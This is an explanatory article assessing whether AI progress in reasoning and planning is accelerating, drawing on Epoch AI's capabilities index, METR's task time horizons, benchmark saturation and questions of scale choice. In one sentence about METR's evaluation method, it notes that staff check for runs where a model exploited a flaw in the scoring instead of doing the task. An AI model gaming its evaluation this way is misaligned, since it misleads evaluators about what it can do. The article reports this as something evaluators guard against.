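# Is AI progress in planning and reasoning accelerating? The evidence and how to judge it

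## What "accelerating" means, and how today's reasoning models work

Frontier AI systems are the most capable AI models at a given date. Nearly all of them are now large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Developers have extended these models to take in images and operate other software. On almost any measure, their results on tests of reasoning and planning have improved fast since 2019. Researchers disagree about whether this improvement is itself getting faster. Some expect progress to level off soon, some see a steady rate, and others see a speed-up that AI now partly causes by helping to build its successors. They disagree about the facts and also, more than one might expect, about which scale to plot progress on.

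### From predicting text to working through a problem

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model assign a probability to every token that could come next in a passage. They then slightly adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Repeating this over trillions of tokens is called pre-training. The model learns a good deal in the process, since predicting the last line of a worked solution takes some understanding of the mathematics. But pre-training doesn't take into account whether an answer is right, so the model also learns to predict mistakes that are common in writing.

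Pre-trained models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so later steps can use earlier results. At first, users got these steps by asking for them. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write a long internal chain of thought before it responds. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Models trained this way to reason before responding are called reasoning models.

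OpenAI published little about its procedure, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published much more four months later. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo and colleagues, 2025) names three ingredients: hard reasoning questions, a reliable way to check answers (a verifier) and enough computing power. Guo and colleagues trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by rewarding a pre-trained model according to fixed rules alone. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists the rules: either the final answer had to match the known one or the program had to run correctly, and the output had to follow a set format.

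The method compares attempts within a group. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one mathematics problem and two succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25. The algorithm makes the two successful chains of thought more probable and the six failures less probable, by an amount that depends on how far each reward is from the average. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, so the problems have to be hard but within the model's reach. R1-Zero had no written solutions to copy, and Guo and colleagues report that it began to check its own work and reconsider its first approach during training. Unlike an older form of reinforcement learning, the method also doesn't need people to rate the model's answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this as its main improvement.

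The dependence on a verifier matters because a computer can check a sum or run a program more easily than it can check a legal strategy or a plan for a hospital. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that the measures on which it found a speed-up cover mainly programming and mathematics, which AI companies have targeted and where checking is easy. Progress could have sped up in those fields without speeding up elsewhere.

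DeepSeek-R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and on software engineering tests it was not much better than the model it was built from. Current systems can use such tools through a harness, the software around a model. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. A model that pursues a task through such a loop is called an agent. Image input widens the range of tools an agent can use. An encoder converts a picture into numerical vectors that the model processes alongside its text tokens, so it can act on a screenshot. Agents make scores harder to compare over time, because a better harness or more computation per answer can raise a score with no change in the model.

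"Reasoning" in this research means reaching an answer through intermediate steps that depend on one another, as in a proof or a diagnosis. "Planning" means choosing a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, under constraints, and revising the sequence when an action fails. Researchers usually use both words to describe how well a model performs, without making claims about what happens inside it. The two overlap in practice. A software task that takes a person a day requires both, so a single success rate doesn't measure them separately.

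### Four shapes a curve can take

Claims about the pace of progress fall under four hypotheses, each predicting a different line on a graph of the best score over time.

| Hypothesis | Shape of the line | Gain over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Flattens, although hard questions remain | Smaller than last year's |
| Constant rate | Straight | Same as last year's |
| Single step up to a faster constant rate | Two straight pieces, the later one steeper | Same as in any year since the bend |
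| Continuing acceleration | Keeps bending upwards | Larger than last year's |

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the most explicit case for a plateau. It uses data on time horizons from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped curve to these data, which rises ever faster up to a turning point and more slowly after it. The turning point fell on 6 June 2025. In their account, capability is the product of two technologies, pre-training and reasoning training. Pre-training improved quickly and then slowed, but reasoning training arrived soon enough to keep capability rising. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing steeply until the last curve passes its turning point, and then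 flattens. On this view, past growth doesn't guarantee future growth, because each new period of growth needed a new invention.

The mechanism is plausible, but the single S-curve has fared badly against newer models. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point, which this fit puts in June 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a measured horizon of 293 minutes. Even if the curve had already reached that height in June, its ceiling would be 586 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 719 a few months after Opus 4.5, though estimates at that length are imprecise. The fit also minimised squared errors in minutes, so a handful of recent models with long horizons determined its shape and the models of 2019 to 2023 had little effect. The two-technology version is harder to dismiss, because it puts the turning point for reasoning at June 2026, later than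 the data Ge and colleagues had.

The case for acceleration rests mainly on two claimed speed-ups. Epoch AI found one on three of the four measures it examined and dates it to 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The other is limited to Anthropic's models. METR estimated in November 2026 that their benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

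Either could be a one-time increase in the rate of progress or the start of a continuing acceleration, and the two look alike at first. For example, a score might rise 10 points a year until some date. If the rate then doubles to 20 and stays there, the score gains 10 points in six months, 20 in a year and 40 in two years. If the rate instead starts at 10 and rises steadily by 20 points a year every year, the gains are 7.5, 20 and 60 points. The accelerating score is behind at six months, level at one year and clearly ahead only during the second year.

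A jump in level also differs from acceleration, because progress can jump once and then continue at its old rate. According to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), a company that uses an unusual amount of computing power on one model can cause such a jump by bringing later progress forward, but it cannot do so again at the same pace. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), concedes that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, its spring 2026 model, with no change in the rate of progress. But he argues that the company's unreleased models rule this out.

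### The same scores on different scales

Suppose five successive models, released at equal intervals, score 1, 10, 50, 90 and 99% on a test. The gains are 9, 40, 40 and 9 percentage points, which looks like a surge followed by a plateau. Commentators have described many real benchmarks this way.

The odds of success are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. For these models, the odds are 1 to 99, 1 to 9, even, 9 to 1 and 99 to 1, so each model's odds are 9 or 11 times those of the one before. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, turns those multiplications into additions.

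| Score | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | | -4.6 | |
| 10% | 9 | -2.2 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 40 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 40 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 9 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

Progress is now almost perfectly even. The surge and the plateau both came from squeezing scores between 0 and 100.

One reason to prefer the second picture is that most tests have few very easy or very hard questions, so a steady rise in ability moves the score slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models the score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's ability and the test's difficulty, with a slope that differs from test to test. If that function is the standard logistic curve, log-odds rise in a straight line with ability. But the logistic curve is an assumption, and a lopsided S might fit the same scores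 about as well while giving different gaps in ability between models.

A logarithmic scale raises a similar difficulty for quantities without an upper limit. A time horizon that goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 minutes at regular intervals curves steeply upward on a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale it forms a straight line, because equal steps stand for equal multiplications. A straight line on that scale is exponential growth, so acceleration there means growth faster than exponential, with the doubling time shrinking from, say, seven months to four. "AI is improving exponentially" and "AI is improving at a constant rate" can therefore both be true of the same data, and people who quote them against each other may not disagree.

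Equal steps on a logarithmic scale are not always equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. They assumed that a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a person, but let the curve take any shape. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model line that improved at a constant rate would therefore appear to speed up in the flat stretch. Frontier models seem to have passed through most of that stretch between March 2023 and early 2025. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4, from March 2023, at 4 minutes, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives 50 minutes for a Claude model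 of early 2025. Some of the 2024 speed-up in time horizons may therefore come from the flat stretch, though Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

Any series that always rises can be rescaled into a straight line or a curve that bends upwards. Rescaling preserves the ranking of the models but changes the size of the gaps between them. Acceleration depends on those gaps, so a claim of acceleration has no meaning until someone has named the scale and given a reason for it.

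### When a test runs out

Changing the scale does not help once a test has no hard questions left. Researchers call this saturation, and it is the most common reason people mistake a flaw in the test for a plateau in AI progress. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a test as saturated when the differences between the top models are too small to tell from noise and their scores are close to the highest the test allows. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation. Five models that all score around 40% may have hit a real obstacle, or the test may be too noisy to separate them. If all five score around 97%, the results are almost no evidence of whether AI is still improving.

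Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found 29 with high or very high saturation. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the error expected from a test of that size. On a test of 400 questions, first and fifth scores of 95% and 93% give 0.93 out of 1, which is "very high". The result is this high because they count 400 questions as if they were 20, to stop very large tests from dominating. Counting all 400 would give 0.24, or "low". In their own checks, counting every question barely changed the ranking of benchmarks, but only 18% stayed in the same category. The index also uses the best observed score as its ceiling, so scores on some of the 29 may have stalled below the maximum possible. There is good evidence that many tests no longer separate the best models, but not for the exact share.

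The true ceiling is often below 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore score about 93.5%, or 2.7 in log-odds. Scores also have a floor. Guessing earns 25% on a four-option test, and Ho and colleagues point out that GPT and GPT-2, two early models of very different ability, would both score zero on a test of advanced mathematics.

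### What good evidence would need

Evidence for or against acceleration should first use a scale that extends beyond what models can do. METR's task collection shows how quickly models can reach the top of a scale. Its longest task takes a person 30 hours, and Todd estimated from Claude Mythos's other scores that its horizon was about 40 hours.

The set of tests should also stay fixed, or a change in the tests will look like a change in the models. This was a risk in 2024, when many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as models trained for those tasks. This requirement conflicts with the previous one, because models eventually answer nearly all the questions in a fixed set, and adding harder questions changes the set. Every long-run measure of AI progress is therefore a compromise between the two requirements.

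Detecting a change of slope requires enough models from before and after it. On the one measure where Epoch AI found no speed-up, it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to rule one out. Unusually slow progress before the change can also make ordinary progress after it look like a surge. METR warns of this in its own Anthropic estimate, since growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. More frequent releases can also be mistaken for faster progress, so Epoch AI fills in values for the days between releases.

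Finally, the claim should predict results before they arrive, because anyone who tries enough curves will find one that fits the past. Epoch AI tried eight, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the earlier models and scored it on later ones, mainly over the following six months. This is a much better test than checking how well a curve fits the data used to draw it, which is all Ge and colleagues could offer for their S-curve. It is still weaker than a real forecast, because the analysts knew the whole record when they chose the curves. They also didn't include an S-curve. Todd came nearer to a forecast in spring 2026 by naming results to watch for, including whether Mythos would manage six-hour tasks 80% of the time and whether the next one or two major models would land above the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index,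 which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

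## Indices that combine many benchmarks

Combined indices can add harder tests and still compare models from different years, because models tested on both the old and new benchmarks link the two sets of results. The statistical method, called item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who took different exams.

### Putting models and tests on one scale

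The basic formula is

chance of success = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question or test, and a is the discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. A model with ability 2 facing a question of difficulty 1 has a 73% chance of success if a = 1, which is σ(1), and a 95% chance if a = 3, which is σ(3).

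Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so analysts work backwards from scores. The log-odds of a score equal a(θ − b), which gives the distance between model and test once a is known. Suppose three models took two tests between them:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not taken |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | not taken | 50% |

If a = 1 for both tests, the middle model is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty, because the log-odds of 88% are about 2. The old model's ability equals that difficulty. The middle model's 12% on the hard test places it 2 units below that test's difficulty, which equals the new model's ability. The new model is therefore 4 units above the old one, although they never took the same test. This distance depends on a. If the hard test has a = 2, the same 12% places the middle model only 1 unit below it, and the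 total distance is 3.

Ho and colleagues applied the method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They fitted the abilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit, because adding 5 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every slope. They therefore gave one easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 150 isn't "15% better" than one at 130.

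The ECI uses each benchmark's average score because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore double its weight. A single ability number also leaves out what a model is particularly good or bad at. The fitted formula still does fairly well, accounting for about 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The exceptions follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

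Such differences matter when the top scores are close. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra scores 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167, so a different mix of tests could have changed which model leads.

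### Three estimates of the speed-up

Epoch AI published the first estimate in a data insight covering 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two straight lines, joined at a bend, to the 17 models that set a record on release. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose the one with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

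A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the analysts compared them using the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters. The evidence favoured the bent line by 13.5 to 1, but the usual correction for small samples cuts that to about 4 to 1, because there were only 17 data points. The 90% interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is 1.3 to 3.1. These figures make a speed-up likely, but its size is uncertain.

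Ho and colleagues tested this kind of search on simulated records in which progress never sped up. Their procedure still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. It found real accelerations quickly, usually detecting a doubled rate within two or three months at moderate noise. In the actual scores, they also found a bend in April 2024, but its ratio of 1.95 was just under the threshold of 2 they had set for a detection. A search for bends is a good way to identify a possible acceleration, but the finding needs support from other methods.

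In April 2026, Epoch AI compared how well eight curves predicted the performance of later models on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a mathematics index, and an index built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML. The candidates were a straight line, a line with a possible bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that keep getting steeper. Separate lines predicted best across all the measures except the WeirdML index. On those three measures, reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

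However, several of the steepening curves also predicted well on each individual measure. The report is therefore good evidence against a constant rate since 2023, but it couldn't show whether the rate had risen once or was still rising.

WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fitted its data best. The benchmark asks a model to solve unusual machine-learning problems by writing working code, with five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Alternatively, progress on WeirdML may have accelerated, but the record from before reasoning models is too short to show it.

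Reinforcement learning should work best on tests like WeirdML, which involves programming and has answers a computer can check, yet WeirdML shows no speed-up. If Epoch AI's explanation is right, part of the gain on other tests depends on tools, many attempts or familiar kinds of task, and a test's subject matters less than one might expect.

The three measures that sped up are also less independent than they look. The mathematics index and the ECI share benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and METR's tasks are mostly software. Ho and colleagues say their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The agreement between the three measures therefore gives little reason to think that progress has also sped up on tasks such as planning a project or weighing conflicting evidence.

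For its third estimate, Epoch AI used scores from 1 September 2026 and left out models released before 2023. A line through the scores of 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for a line through 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

These newer data bear on the question the April report left open. The record ECI score rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If progress had kept accelerating strongly, the later rate should have been visibly higher. The ECI data up to June 2026 are much more consistent with a single step up to a faster, constant rate.

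Anthropic's models, by contrast, gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and about 22 a year from there to Claude Fable 5. That agrees with the speed-up METR estimated from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. But some of the later gain was catching up, since Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind the record and Fable 5 set a new one.

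### Why the bend comes before reasoning models

The data insight dates the speed-up to April 2024, with a 90% interval that ends on 19 August. The first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September. Even if reasoning models caused the speed-up, it seems to have started before they were available.

Part of the answer is that the two lines Epoch AI fitted in the data insight had to meet, so they couldn't show a jump. When the real record jumps, a line fitted this way has to start rising early to reach the higher scores. The September 2026 analysis, which didn't require the lines to meet, illustrates the effect. On the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at 132.6. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model.

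A problem with one date also has a small effect. The data insight lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with a score of 132.3 and a date of 24 May 2024. The September 2026 table lists two versions, a May version that scored 127.2 and a September version that scored 132.7. With the May version's lower score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet takes the record in June instead, and the best-fitting bend moves about five weeks later, to mid-May.

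Models without reasoning training also improved faster during 2024. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus barely passed it almost a year later with 126.5. The longest lead on the index since GPT-4's was o1's, which lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Among non-reasoning models, GPT-4.5 reached 137.6 in February 2025. These models had gained 0.3 points in one year and 11 in the next, so their average gain of 6 points a year doesn't describe either year well.

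Eleven points a year is not far below the 14 of reasoning models. The early scores are uncertain by several points each, so the figure of 11 is only approximate. But the simplest reading of the dates is that progress sped up in early 2024 after an unusually slow year, and that reasoning models then brought a jump in scores and perhaps somewhat faster progress. Epoch AI's April report also warns against a clean division by type of model. In the same few months, companies were using more computing power per answer and doing more reinforcement learning after pre-training.

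### Testing the trend on newer models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 after Epoch AI had drawn the September 2026 line, so the model can be used to test the line. The line gives 168.0 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Epoch AI built the interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the scores and then allowing for the usual scatter of record-setting models around the line.

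Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch AI gave it a score of 174 in its newsletter of 11 November. That was six points above the trend line, which would reach 174 in April 2027. The top of the interval on the release date was 173.9, so whether the score falls inside the interval depends on rounding.

If the old trend still held, a new record-setting model would have a 5% chance of scoring above the interval. With three such models, the chance that at least one would do so is about 14%, assuming their scores are independent. The result is somewhat surprising under a constant rate, but one score isn't enough to show what replaced that rate. If the rate had doubled to 28 points a year in June 2026, the record would have been 173.8 on 9 November, and a one-time jump of six points would have produced almost the same score.

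Scores from later models can help distinguish these possibilities. The old trend gives about 173 for 1 April 2027, the old trend plus a one-time jump gives 179, and a rate that doubled in June gives 185. Single models often miss the trend line by a few points, so even then it would take more than one release to be confident.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2, released about a week earlier, on the ECI. Because two companies have reached the same level, a quirk in one model's results is less likely to explain the high score. However, both scores come from the same version of the index, so a change in the scale could have raised both.

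The scale had probably changed. According to Epoch AI's notes on the index, each update fits all the models and benchmarks together, so a model's score can change without retesting. In July 2026 alone, the institute added seven benchmarks to the index. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 in Lee's analysis, close to the September line, but 169 in the November newsletter. That three-point rise is half the distance between Fable 5.2 and the line.

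Earlier updates had smaller effects on record-setting models. Apart from the redated Gemini model, no record-setting model that appears in both the data insight and the September 2026 table had its score change by more than 1.3 points. Scores well above 150 may be less stable, because both of the scale's fixed points are at or below 150. High scores also call for caution because, according to Ho and colleagues, few models have done well on the newest tests, so the fit probably overstates how hard those tests are. Later results can change the estimate.

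If the update raised all the leading models' scores by as much as it raised GPT-6 Astra's, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 171 on the September scale, well inside the interval. If GPT-6 Astra's score rose only because of its own new results, Fable 5.2's 174 is still a borderline surprise. A fair test would refit the trend to the November scores of all the older models and compare Fable 5.2 with it.

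Revisions to a second index, the Intelligence Index, can be mistaken for progress. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 53. Two months later, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put the same model level with GPT-6.2 Sol, at 57, and GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points higher. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's September score with GPT-6.2 Astra's score of about 62 would suggest a gain of 9 points, but 4 of those points came from changes to the index.

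OpenAI's gains on that index were similar when each was measured within a single version of it. GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra after about ten weeks. Two gains by one company are very little evidence, but they show no speed-up over the autumn.

### Whether equal steps mean equal gains in ability

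Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That depends on the index's assumption that scores on every test follow a logistic curve, with tests differing only in difficulty and discrimination.

An error in a test's estimated discrimination could produce a false speed-up. In the earlier example with three models, using a = 1 for a hard test whose true value was 2 doubled the measured distance from the middle model to the new one. Many new reasoning tests appeared in 2024, so such an error would fall right where the bend is. The fit estimates discrimination separately for each test, which should prevent most of the problem. But it has only a fraction of the possible scores, and the newest tests have the fewest good results.

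Adding new reasoning tests can also change what the index measures. If models are improving faster at mathematics than at other skills, adding mathematics tests makes the index rise faster even when progress in each skill is steady. WeirdML, which has kept the same test throughout, shows no acceleration, as we would expect if the changing mix of tests caused the acceleration in the index. But WeirdML's short early record and unusual conditions explain its result just as well, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

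Only a large distortion would remove the bend in the data insight altogether. A point gained after April 2024 would have to represent about 54% as much progress as a point gained before. The 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would then represent about the same advance as the 11 points from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and people who used all three models could reasonably disagree about whether they do. A modest distortion could still weaken the speed-up considerably.

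The ECI is only an indirect guide to practical usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. A steady rise in scores could therefore bring little practical benefit until models meet the standard a job requires, and then a great deal.

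Comparing the dates when models reached the same score avoids the problem of uneven spacing on the scale. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and no model without reasoning training passed that score until GPT-4.5 in February 2025, five and a half months later. Stretching or squeezing the scale wouldn't change that lead, but the two scores are close enough that measurement error could change its length. The initial jump from reasoning models is therefore safer evidence than the change in slope, which depends on comparing gains on different parts of the scale.

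## How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability in terms of the working time of a skilled person. This unit is more familiar than a point on the ECI, which has no meaning outside the index, and the scale has no upper limit. Many claims that AI progress is accelerating are based on METR's graph of these horizons. The method is simple, but its newest measurements are the least certain.

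### Timing people, then testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combines three collections of tasks. The first has 66 single steps from a software developer's work, each taking a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The second, HCAST, covers longer problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The third, RE-Bench, has machine-learning research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, describes one of the longest tasks, which is to write a program that matches payments across currencies and time zones and avoids duplicates. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes.

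METR first pays professionals to attempt the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the time a tester needed when checking the task.

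METR then runs each model six times on every task, using a harness that gives it tools. The tasks have clear criteria that a program can use to score the model's work. Staff also look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, but difficulty comes from human working time rather than from the models' scores.

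Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours. A long task in METR's sense is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour.

### What the gap between 50% and 80% shows

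METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%. For this model, tasks have to be about ten times shorter to raise the odds of success from even to 4 to 1.

GPT-5's curve was steeper. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's original estimates for it as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of only 5.5. The two points determine each model's whole curve:

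| Length of task for a person | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 81% |
| 12 hours | 21% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 13% | 40% |

On these curves, Opus 4.6 is much better than GPT-5 at long tasks but still fails almost one in ten tasks that take a person 15 minutes. Its curve is shallow because the time a task takes a person only partly determines how hard it is for an AI model, which fails some short tasks and completes some long ones.

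Many failures also recur when a model retries the same task. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore have helped with only some of its failures.

A shallow curve makes the 50% horizon very sensitive to small changes in success rate. If Opus 4.6 succeeded on 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, and its curve kept the same slope, its horizon would double to about 24 hours. A few lucky or unlucky results on long tasks can therefore look like several months of progress.

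The choice of threshold can also change the apparent pace. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, six months apart, the 50% horizon grew 5.2 times, which implies a doubling every two and a half months. The 80% horizon grew 2.8 times, which implies a doubling every four months. Part of the difference comes from a change of tasks, since METR later raised its 50% estimate for GPT-5 to about three hours. The gap also narrowed with the next record-setting model, Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, which reached four hours at 80%, according to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR says the long-run trends at the two thresholds are very similar, so the wide gap for Opus 4.6 probably doesn't mark a lasting change.

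### From seven months to four

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which multiplies it by about 3.3 each year. They noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024, but they had few models to go on.

In January 2026, METR (2026) got a clearer result by re-estimating the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time over the whole record was 196 days, close to the earlier figure. Since 2023, however, it had been a little over four months, which means horizons grew about sevenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the rate of progress since 2023 was about 1.6 times the original rate.

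The speed-up was starting to show earlier. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time for the length of task AI can finish at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for expecting much faster progress, with AI finishing eight-hour tasks by then, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours.

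The horizons that Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* allow a rough comparison of successive periods:

| Period | Growth in 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1, March 2023 to December 2024 | 4 to 40 minutes | 6 months |
| o1 to GPT-5, December 2024 to August 2025 | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 4 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, August 2025 to February 2026 | 3 to 12 hours | 3 months |

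Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from about 2 to 30 minutes, but this can't explain why the doubling time became shorter in 2025. Models left that range around the start of 2025. If they had kept improving at a constant rate, METR's line should then have become less steep, but it became steeper. Correcting for difficulty would therefore make the speed-up after 2024 look larger, although it would remove part of the earlier growth.

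Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By this rule, the ECI's growth rates before and after April 2024 imply doubling times of about seven and four months, almost exactly METR's two figures. The match isn't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested. It does show that the relation between the two measures stayed roughly the same when both sped up.

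It is harder to tell whether the horizon's growth rate rose once or is still rising. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve on which the doubling time keeps shrinking. The later drop in doubling time from four months to three would fit continuing acceleration, but that drop depends entirely on the estimate for Opus 4.6.

### The shortage of long tasks

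To place a model on the curve, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. METR's *February 2026 progress report* says that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but people had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the others are estimates.

Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of its limits. METR's confidence interval for the model's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted by Timothy Lee, stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy". If GPT-5's horizon was three hours, the low end of the interval implies that the horizon has doubled about every eight months since GPT-5, slower than the original trend, while the high end implies a doubling every six weeks.

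The problem became worse with Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added an early version of the model to the graph in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The record also has gaps as well as wide intervals. At that time, METR had no published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says that its limited staff can't test every release and that each evaluation takes at least one or two weeks.

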